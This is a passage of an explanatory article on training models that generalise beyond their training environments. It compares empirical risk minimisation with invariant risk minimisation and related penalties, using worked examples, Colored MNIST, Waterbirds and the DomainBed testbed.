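# Empirical risk minimisation and invariance-based training when data are scarce and models are over-parametrised

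## Empirical risk minimisation, invariance and over-parametrised models

An image classifier that recognises cows in ordinary photographs can fail on a cow photographed on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service, gave to three pictures of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". A plausible explanation is that most photographs of cows also show grass, so grass predicts the label almost as well as the animal does. Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from cameras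 that had supplied training data and 41% from cameras that had not.

Researchers disagree about how to train a model that relies on the animal and not on the grass. They disagree most when examples are few and the model has more parameters than examples, because many different models then fit the training data equally well. Some researchers think invariance helps. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed gathering data under several sets of conditions and penalising relations that change from one set to the next. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared many methods and concluded that ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, suffices if done well. A third view is that neither approach works unless one also limits how closely the model fits its training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues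 (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, supported this view with experiments, and Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a version of it for linear classifiers.

### Empirical risk minimisation and its assumptions

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ (the pixels of a photograph, say) with a label $y_i$ ("cow"). A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how far a prediction $f(x_i)$ lies from $y_i$. ERM chooses the model with the lowest average loss:

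$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the hypothesis class, the set of models from which training picks one. The average is the "empirical risk". It is used in place of the true risk, the expected loss over all the data the model might be given, which nobody can compute from a finite sample. If the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them and weights each source only by the number of examples it contributes.

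When is the stand-in a good one? Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, one of whom lists three assumptions behind ERM:

- Training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The capacity of the hypothesis class is small relative to the number of examples. Capacity means, roughly, how many different patterns the class can fit, and the usual guarantees need the ratio of capacity to $n$ to go to zero as $n$ grows.
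- The hypothesis class contains a model with zero error. (Without one, ERM can still find the best model available, but it can't reach zero test error.)

The cow on the beach example violates the assumption about distributions. Large neural networks violate the one about capacity, since they often have at least as many parameters as training examples. A class of straight lines violates the last assumption if the true function is $y = x^2$, because no line has zero error and the best-fitting line depends on which values of $x$ the sample contains.

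These conditions are sufficient for ERM to succeed, but not necessary. Networks far too large to meet the capacity condition routinely predict well on new data from the training distribution. The problems in this subject arise when the first two conditions both fail.

### Environments, core features and spurious features

An environment is data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital, with one camera or in one country. Wald and colleagues give the example of X-ray images that carry traces of the hospital where they were taken. A model may learn to use those traces, which will cause errors on images from other hospitals.

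Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets, which discards the information needed to notice that a correlation is unreliable. The handwritten digits behind the MNIST benchmark, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that both sets would be similar. Suppose instead that one keeps two collections of cow pictures separate, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both collections, but its strength differs, which is evidence against relying on it.

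A core feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same in all the environments of interest. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The same paper makes the distinction exact with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

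Each arrow means that the right side generates the left, and $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $v$. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be a dose, $Y$ the patient's response, and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge attached to the patient. The task is to predict $Y$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

Least-squares regression has three sensible choices of input. On $X_1$ alone the coefficient is 1. On $X_2$ alone it is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$. With both inputs, $X_1$ gets $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ gets $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. Putting in the numbers:

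| Inputs to the regression | Coefficient | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ alone | on $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | on $X_2$ | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | on $X_1$ | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | on $X_2$ | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone is unchanged. $X_1$ is the core feature and $X_2$ the spurious one.

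ERM nevertheless puts nearly all its weight on $X_2$, which reduces its error in the training environments. The gauge reading differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, while the dose differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 10 or 20. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the rule that uses both inputs has a mean squared error of about 0.91, against 10 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the rule $\hat Y = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so using the feature can improve accuracy on data that resemble the training set.

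The cost appears when the gauge breaks. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments in which something else sets $X_2$, for instance to a constant one million. The pooled rule then predicts a response of more than 900,000. The rule based on $X_1$ is as accurate as before. Their formal target is the worst case over all environments, including those nobody has sampled. If $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of a model $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments, the quantity to minimise is

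$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max\,\{\, R^e(f) \,:\, e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}} \,\}$$

OOD stands for "out of distribution". In the example, $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only linear rule for which this quantity is finite.

### Invariant risk minimisation and related penalties

With three named variables one can simply try each regression and see which coefficients move. Pixels don't come labelled as causes and effects, so a method for images has to find the core feature as well as use it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so that the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. (The name "classifier" covers regression too.) The IRM problem is

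$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

Minimising the sum over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ favours accurate predictions, as in ERM. The constraint, which ERM lacks, requires the same $w$ to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every training environment, where $\bar w$ ranges over all possible classifiers. For squared error, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features, so inputs with the same features must have the same average label in every training environment. A representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint, but one that keeps $X_2$ does not, because the best coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other.

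This is hard to solve as it stands, since checking the constraint means solving another minimisation inside the first. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. Measuring the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier turned out badly: in the three-variable example that distance jumps exactly at the invariant solution, where one would want it to fall smoothly to zero. They measured instead how steeply the loss changes when one adjusts $w$, which is zero at an optimum. They also fixed $w$, because one can shrink $\Phi$ and enlarge $w$ by the same factor without altering any prediction, and that would let training drive the penalty towards zero for free. The result is IRMv1, the form people use in practice:

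$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire predictor. The dummy scalar $w$ multiplies its output and always equals 1. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the rate at which the environment's risk would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1, and $\lambda \geq 0$ is the penalty's weight. When $\lambda = 0$, the method is ERM with equal weight on each environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes the relaxation as requiring only that the fixed classifier be approximately locally optimal in each environment, which is weaker than the original constraint.

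For the pooled rule from the example, $\Phi = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, the gradient of the risk with respect to the scale of the predictions is about +0.59 in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and about −0.59 in the other. Scaling the predictions down slightly would reduce the risk in the first environment, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM selects this rule, but the penalty squares each gradient separately and is about 0.34 in each environment. Only two linear rules have zero penalty in both environments. One is $\hat Y = X_1$, and the other always predicts zero and is ruled out by the risk term. The risks of the pooled rule add up to 1.9 and those of $\hat Y = X_1$ to 30, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for $\hat Y = X_1$ than for the pooled rule only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

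An invariance penalty here means any term that grows when the model behaves differently across environments. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), minimises $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m) + \sum_e R_e$, the total risk plus a weight $\beta$ times the variance of the risks across the $m$ environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimises the loss on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss, without adding a penalty. Distribution-matching methods penalise differences in the learned features themselves. MMD uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, and CORAL, in the form given in *Deep CORAL* (2016), uses the squared difference between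 two feature covariance matrices.

These methods behave differently on the three-variable example. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the pooled rule has 0.92 and 0.96, so the variance term in V-REx penalises the core feature. According to the V-REx paper, the method does poorly in general when the noise in $Y$ varies between environments. Matching feature distributions also penalises $X_1$, because its variance differs between the two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a worst-case objective such as group DRO leads to the same kind of solution as minimising some weighted average of the training risks, and minimising any such average puts a large weight on $X_2$. IRM gets this example right because its definition of invariance allows the noise to change. On other problems the ranking can reverse, for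 instance when the distribution of inputs also shifts.

### Over-parametrisation, interpolation and the minimum-norm solution

The discussion so far assumed enough data to know each environment's risk, but in practice models are trained on a finite sample. A model is over-parametrised if it has enough parameters, relative to the number of examples, to fit that sample exactly. Fitting every training example, so that training error is zero, is called interpolation. For classifiers, Wald and colleagues also require every example to lie on the correct side of the decision boundary by some positive margin. Without a margin, any classifier could be made to interpolate by adding a special case for each training point.

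The smallest case has one equation and two unknowns. Let a model predict $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and let the only training example have $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ and label 5. Exact fit requires

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

and infinitely many pairs satisfy it. The pair (5, 0) uses only $x_1$. The pair (0, 2.5) uses only $x_2$. Both have zero training error, and they disagree about almost every new input. A second example with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and label 5 would settle the matter in favour of (5, 0), but with scarce data there is no second example.

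Something other than the data must then pick the solution. Regularisation is the general name for a preference among models that favours simple ones. It is explicit when the designer adds it, usually as a term that penalises large weights. Minimising $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2 + \lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, known as ridge regression, gives

$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{5}{5+\lambda}\,(1, 2)$$

(Here $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty on the size of the weights, not an invariance penalty.) At $\lambda = 5$ the solution is (0.5, 1), which predicts 2.5 where the label is 5, so a strong penalty prevents interpolation. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. Of all the pairs that fit exactly, (1, 2) has the smallest length, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0).

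Regularisation is implicit when it comes from the training procedure. Gradient descent starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For this example that direction is always a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through (1, 2) and stop where it meets the line of exact solutions, at (1, 2). Ridge regression gives the same solution as its penalty shrinks to zero, but here no penalty was added. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) states the result for linear regression with any number of weights, and *Deep learning* (2021) sets out the connection with the "ridgeless" limit. The result depends on the starting point. Weights that start at (5, 0) stay there, since the loss is already zero. For logistic regression on separable data, the corresponding solution is the classifier with the largest margin.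 Sagawa and colleagues also count early stopping, which ends training before the fit is exact, as implicit regularisation, although someone has to choose when to stop.

In the example, the minimum-norm solution gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$ only because $x_2$ had the larger value. If $x_2$ is the spurious feature, this could be bad luck, but the argument that scarce data push models towards spurious features starts from the suspicion that it happens systematically.

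"Simple" has an exact meaning for linear models trained from zero but a looser one for deep networks, and it is uncertain how far the linear picture applies to them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) offers the minimum norm as a guide to linear models but warns against relying on it. On MNIST, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 on raw pixels and 390 after a preprocessing step, and the smaller norm did not indicate the better classifier. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) proved that implicit regularisation drives every norm towards infinity on some natural matrix-completion problems, a standard test case for theories of deep learning. They suggested that implicit regularisation is better described as a preference for low rank.

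### Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and worst-group error

Two artificial datasets recur throughout the literature. Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from the MNIST images of handwritten digits, in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with probability $p^e$, which depends on the environment.

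The swap probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, while colour agrees with it 80% and 90% of the time in training and only 10% at test. The random flips in step 2 make the problem hard, because without them shape would predict the label perfectly and using colour could not improve training accuracy. With the flips, no rule based on shape alone can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy, and a model with perfect training accuracy must have memorised some of the flipped labels.

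Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for their 2019 paper on group DRO. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The balanced validation set makes it easier to choose settings that work for rare groups, and they warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

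Waterbirds has a single training set, divided into groups rather than environments. Each group combines a label $y$ with a spurious attribute $a$, here the background. Group labels require someone to know the spurious attribute in advance and annotate it, whereas environment labels record only where an example came from.

Average accuracy says little about such data, because the rare groups barely affect it. The usual measure is worst-group error, which Sagawa and colleagues write in their 2020 paper as

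$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\} \,\big|\, (y, a) = g\,\big]$$

The worst-group error is the highest error rate within any group $g$. A classifier that used only the background would be wrong on about 5% of the Waterbirds training images, but its worst-group error would be 100%.

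## The case for invariance: several environments can expose an easy spurious feature

The argument that invariance helps when data are scarce comes from a dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. The argument begins when Eric points out that large neural networks violate the capacity assumption behind ERM.

Irma replies that the usual training procedures select the lowest-capacity model that fits the data exactly. But spurious correlations are often simpler to detect than the phenomenon of interest, so low-capacity solutions tend to rely on them. For example, a large green texture is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. Eric concludes that a shortage of examples forces one to regularise, and that "regularization comes with the danger of absorbing easy spurious correlations".

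Several environments help because a feature that is easy to learn may not predict the label equally well in all of them. A method that compares environments can reject the green texture however easy it is to detect, whereas regularisation ignores which environment each example came from.

Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. The preference for the smallest-norm fit is established for linear models but not for deep networks. ("Capacity" also changes meaning here, from a property of a class of models to the size of one model's weights.) The claim that spurious features are simpler is a generalisation from experience. The evidence Arjovsky and colleagues cite includes the finding that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture.

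In "Invariant Risk Minimization", Eric conjectures that invariance "could sometimes help fight the issues of small data and over-parametrization". Neither of the paper's two experiments tests this, because neither uses a small dataset. The first extends the paper's three-variable example to ten-dimensional features, with 1,000 examples from each of three environments and only 20 inputs. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, usually by orders of magnitude, but a lack of data did not cause ERM's errors. The second experiment, Colored MNIST, has 50,000 training images.

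*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) later examined the conditions the conjecture concerns. IRM methods that worked in typical settings did much worse when the model was made slightly larger or the training data was cut. This is evidence against IRM as people implement it, but comparing environments might still help in principle, and Irma has an example meant to show that it could.

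### An easy spurious feature in numbers

Irma's example has $n$ training examples and $2n$ inputs. Half of the inputs form the matrix $X_1$ and the other half the matrix $X_2$, with one row per example, and $Y$ is the column of labels:

$$Y = 10^6 \, X_1\alpha_1, \qquad X_2 = 10^6 \, Y \alpha_2^\top e$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed unit vectors, and $e$ is a number that depends on the environment, 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Only the second link changes between environments. There is no noise, so $X_1$ predicts $Y$ perfectly in every environment.

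Within a single environment, a model that uses only $X_1$ needs the weights $10^6\alpha_1$, whose norm is $10^6$. Since $\alpha_2^\top\alpha_2 = 1$, we have $X_2\alpha_2 = 10^6 e Y$, so a model that uses only $X_2$ can recover $Y$ exactly with the weights $\alpha_2/(10^6 e)$.

| Inputs used | Weights | Norm at $e = 1$ | Norm at $e = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ alone | $10^6\alpha_1$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |
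| $X_2$ alone | $\alpha_2/(10^6 e)$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

Both models have zero training error, but the spurious one is smaller by a factor of at least a trillion. The minimum-norm solution in a single environment therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$. More examples from the same environment would not change this, because $X_2$ is a perfect predictor there at any sample size.

The same table contains the evidence against $X_2$, whose weights differ by a factor of ten between the environments, while the weights on $X_1$ are identical. Eric expects an invariance-based method to detect that the regression from $X_1$ is the same in every environment once $X_2$ is excluded.

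$X_2$ is "easy" here only because its values are enormous. If someone recorded $X_2$ in units $10^{12}$ times larger, the weights on it at $e = 1$ would have norm $10^6$, the same as the weights on $X_1$. The example shows that a minimum-norm preference can favour a spurious feature, but not that natural spurious features have this advantage. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* notes that for natural data it had remained unclear what makes a feature easy to learn. For regression, the paper ties the simplicity of the spurious feature to the largest eigenvalue of that feature's covariance matrix, which is its variance in the direction where it varies most, and $X_2$ is very simple by that measure.

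### What happens when ERM pools the two environments

The dialogue only compares the two regressions, but ERM would pool the data. No single set of weights on $X_2$ fits both environments, since one needs $10^{-6}\alpha_2$ and the other $10^{-7}\alpha_2$. Solving the smallest case shows what the minimum-norm solution does instead.

Let $n = 2$, with one example from each environment. Let $X_1$ be the identity matrix, so that the first example has $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and the second has $x_1 = (0, 1)$, and let $\alpha_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Both labels are then $y = 10^6/\sqrt2 \approx 707{,}107$. Every row of $X_2$ is a multiple of $\alpha_2$, so the minimum-norm solution has weights $c\,\alpha_2$ on $X_2$ for some number $c$. Write $s = 10^6 c$. The contribution of $X_2$ to a prediction is then $e\,s\,y$, and exact fit requires the two weights on $X_1$ to supply the rest:

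$$w_1 = y\,(1 - s,\; 1 - 10s)$$

Every value of $s$ gives an exact fit. The true rule is $s = 0$. The squared norm of the weights is

$$y^2\big[(1-s)^2 + (1-10s)^2\big] + 10^{-12}s^2$$

and the last term is negligible, because $y^2$ is $5 \times 10^{11}$. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $202s = 22$, so $s = 11/101 \approx 0.109$. The solution is

$$w_1 \approx (630{,}095,\; -63{,}010), \qquad c \approx 1.09 \times 10^{-7}$$

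The next table shows the rule's fit on the two training examples and its predictions for $x_1 = (0, 1)$ in other environments, where the correct answer is always the same. All values are in thousands.

| $x_1$ | $e$ | From $X_1$ | From $X_2$ | Prediction | True label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), training | 1 | 630.1 | 77.0 | 707.1 | 707.1 |
| (0, 1), training | 10 | −63.0 | 770.1 | 707.1 | 707.1 |
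| (0, 1), new | 20 | −63.0 | 1,540.2 | 1,477.2 | 707.1 |
| (0, 1), new | −1 | −63.0 | −77.0 | −140.0 | 707.1 |
| (0, 1), new | 1 | −63.0 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 707.1 |

At $e = 20$ the prediction is more than twice the true value, and at $e = -1$ it has the wrong sign. The last row is perhaps the most striking, since $e = 1$ is a training environment. The rule fits the training example from that environment exactly, but its prediction for another input from the same environment is 2% of the true value.

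Pooling has nevertheless reduced the model's reliance on $X_2$. In a single environment $X_2$ supplied almost the whole prediction, whereas here $X_1$ supplies 89% of the first prediction. Some reliance on $X_2$ remains because mixing the two features lowers the norm, from $10^6$ for the true rule to about 633,000. The same calculation also gives $s = 11/101$ for any even number of examples $n$, provided that $X_1$ is the identity matrix, the entries of $\alpha_1$ are equal and each environment contains half of the examples.

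How far pooling helps depends on how much the environments differ. If $e$ were 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 10, $s$ would be about 0.95. $X_2$ would then supply 95% of the first prediction and slightly more than all of the second, with a norm of only about 48,000. An invariance method would also have a weaker signal, because the weights needed on $X_2$ would differ by only 10%. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text classification, varies the strength of the spurious correlations across its training environments.

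ERM would find the true rule if it had a third training example, $x_1 = (0, 1)$ at $e = 1$, with its true label. The three examples would give three equations for three unknowns (two weights on $X_1$ and the number $c$), and the true rule would be the only exact fit. Later in the dialogue, Eric says more generally that when some model in the class has zero error in every environment, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for it, although this would take data from a great many environments.

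The example does have the structure that Irma describes. With $n$ examples, ERM needs only one more to find the right rule, provided that the extra example breaks the tie. A method that discarded $X_2$ because its weights disagree would find the right rule from the original two examples, since two equations determine the two weights on $X_1$. IRMv1 is not obviously such a method, because its penalty is zero at every exact fit.

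### Colored MNIST

IRM became well known for its result on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but is usually wrong at test. According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), each of the two training environments has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels, or 392 inputs per image. In the code that Arjovsky and colleagues released, the network has two hidden layers of 390 units. It therefore has about 306,000 parameters for 50,000 training images, so it is over-parametrised by a simple count.

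The accuracies in the paper are as follows.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse at test than guessing, which would give 50%. The greyscale model is an "oracle" because someone who already knew colour was spurious removed it from the images. IRM came within about six percentage points of the greyscale model at test, and the only extra information it used was which environment each image came from. IRM's test accuracy varied more between runs than the others', with a spread of 2.5 points against 0.6 for ERM. Its accuracy also fell by about four points from training to test. A rule based only on shape should do equally well on both, so the network probably still used colour to some extent.

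This is good evidence that comparing environments can expose a spurious feature, but it is much less relevant to the argument about scarcity. ERM used colour because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, with an average accuracy of 85% against 75%. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right in both training environments, so the most accurate rule for new images from those environments ignores shape. ERM would therefore rely on colour even with unlimited data and no regularisation. A test of Irma's argument would need a core feature that predicts the training labels at least as well as the spurious one, as $X_1$ does in her example, and too few training examples to make ERM use that core feature.

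### Settings that kept the network from fitting every label

IRM's training accuracy of 70.8% means that the network got about three training labels in ten wrong. It was nowhere near interpolation, although it had six times as many parameters as images. The paper's main text doesn't dwell on this, but the training settings go a long way towards explaining it. According to *Fishr* (2021), which reused them unchanged, Arjovsky and colleagues selected them by a random search over 50 trials. Three of them matter most here:

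- An explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights, with a coefficient of about 0.0011. Ahuja and colleagues list the same value in their account of the code.
- A limit of 501 training steps. Each step uses all the images, so the network sees the dataset 501 times and then training stops, whatever the error.
- A penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 91,257 from step 190 onwards. Before that step the released code gives the invariance penalty a weight of only 1.

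After the jump, the code also divides the whole loss by $\lambda$ to keep the gradients in a reasonable range. The label-fitting term then has about 1/91,000 of the weight of the invariance penalty. From step 190, training therefore strongly favours equalising the network's behaviour across environments and does hardly anything to make it fit the remaining labels.

ERM had no invariance penalty and still reached only 87.4% training accuracy, a little above the 85% that colour gives without any memorising. A later adaptation of the code trains ERM with the same weight decay (a penalty on the weights) and the same number of steps as IRM. If the original ERM runs used these settings too, weight decay and early stopping were probably enough to keep either method from fitting every label, and the invariance penalty accounts for the further drop to 70.8% under IRM. This is an inference, because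 Arjovsky and colleagues did not report runs that removed the settings one at a time.

IRM's results were sensitive to the timing of the jump. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reran the original code with the jump at different steps. On Colored MNIST, IRM worked only for particular choices, roughly between steps 200 and 300, and on an extended version of the dataset it did not work very well for any choice. With batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over the current batch, IRM consistently worked relatively well on Colored MNIST, even without a jump. This suggests that some of the fragility came from the optimisation and not from the idea of invariance.

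*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the standard practice on Colored MNIST is to select the best settings with validation data from the test environment, and that earlier work also picked the ranges to search by "peeking at test-domain performance". Someone with only the two training environments could not do this, so the 66.9% is best read as what IRM can reach on this problem when the settings suit it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes more generally that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and overfits when the training environments are limited.

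Irma's example concerns models that fit every training example, but the paper's main success came from a network whose settings kept it well short of fitting them all. This difference is awkward for the argument about scarce data.

### Thin data and low capacity

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses, one of which appeared on Colored MNIST itself. They plotted the probability that the label is 1 against the network's output, separately for each environment. For a perfectly invariant model, the curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, but they separated where the output was very high or very low, a range that contained few images. The researchers suspected that this was because small differences between environments are hard to estimate from so few images, and a method can't remove a difference that it can't estimate.

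If this problem appears only in the tails with 25,000 images per environment, it could appear everywhere in a dataset of a few hundred. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied sample size and the diversity of the environments, and its results suggest that invariant methods are most brittle when both are limited. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose source is correlated with the label, lists sample size and the strength and prevalence of the spurious correlation among the conditions that limit IRM's advantage in practice. The number of environments is also a constraint, because the IRM paper's guarantee for linear models needs many more than the two that sufficed on Colored MNIST.

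The other weakness concerns models that are too simple. Irma's illustration is $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the environment. Suppose the variance is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, and the model must be a straight line. ERM on equal amounts of pooled data predicts a constant 2.5, the average label, with a mean squared error of 19.25. But the average label is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so no constant other than zero satisfies the invariance requirement, and no sloping line does either. Zero satisfies it only because a representation that discards everything leaves nothing to rescale. Always predicting zero gives an error of 25.5, so invariance has made the model worse even though $X$ is the only cause of $Y$.

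Eric concludes that invariance should have a better chance with high-capacity models. For low-capacity problems he would use cross-validation, which scores each setting on data held out from training, to turn the penalty down and "fall back to good old ERM". This fallback has no downside in principle, but whether it works depends on which data one holds out. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the labels better than shape does. Cross-validation on images held out from those environments would therefore select ERM and turn off the penalty, even though the penalty helped on this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this in their first experiment by choosing $\lambda$ on a separate environment ($e = 5$), which requires having an extra environment.

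## The case for empirical risk minimisation: penalties seldom beat a well-tuned baseline

Eric keeps ERM as a fallback for low-capacity problems, but some researchers think it should be the default for most problems. Their argument is simplest when the label is close to a fixed function of the input. People usually label photographs by looking at them, so a photograph gets the same label whichever camera took it, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the same in every environment. With enough data and a large enough model, ERM learns this function. The IRM constraint then adds nothing, because a representation that keeps the whole input already satisfies it.

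In the three-variable example with the dose and the gauge, by contrast, the average response for a given dose and gauge reading changes between environments. Colored MNIST also differs, because the colour depends on the randomly flipped label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the exception among the seven datasets they used. In the other six, the environment affects which images appear but probably not how an image maps to its label.

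The weak point in this argument is "with enough data". A sample with hardly any cows on beaches does not determine the function for cows on beaches, so the result there depends on regularisation. The case for ERM therefore also depends on the drawbacks of penalties. A penalty can reduce accuracy by ruling out useful features, and it requires someone to record which environment each example came from. It also has a weight $\lambda$, and finding the best value would require data from the test environment, which are not yet available. ERM has settings too, such as the learning rate, but held-out training data are enough to choose them reasonably well.

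### DomainBed

Domain generalisation means training on several environments to predict in a new one. Before 2020, papers on it used different datasets, networks and tuning methods, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the IRM paper, built a software testbed called DomainBed to run every method under the same conditions.

It has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of the picture. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. The protocol has five steps:

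1. Hide one environment for testing and train on the others. Do this for each environment in turn.
2. Split the data from each environment 80/20, and keep the smaller part for choosing settings.
3. For each algorithm and test environment, draw 20 random combinations of settings and train a model with each.
4. Pick one of the 20 models with a fixed selection rule.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

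The first version, from July 2020, compared nine algorithms and took 45,900 trained networks. The version published in 2021 compared fourteen and took 58,000. Both used three selection rules for step 4:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data pooled from the training environments. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with one training environment missing, scores the model on that environment, and averages over the possible choices. The best settings are then used to retrain on all the training environments. It assumes that the training and test environments come from a common population of environments.
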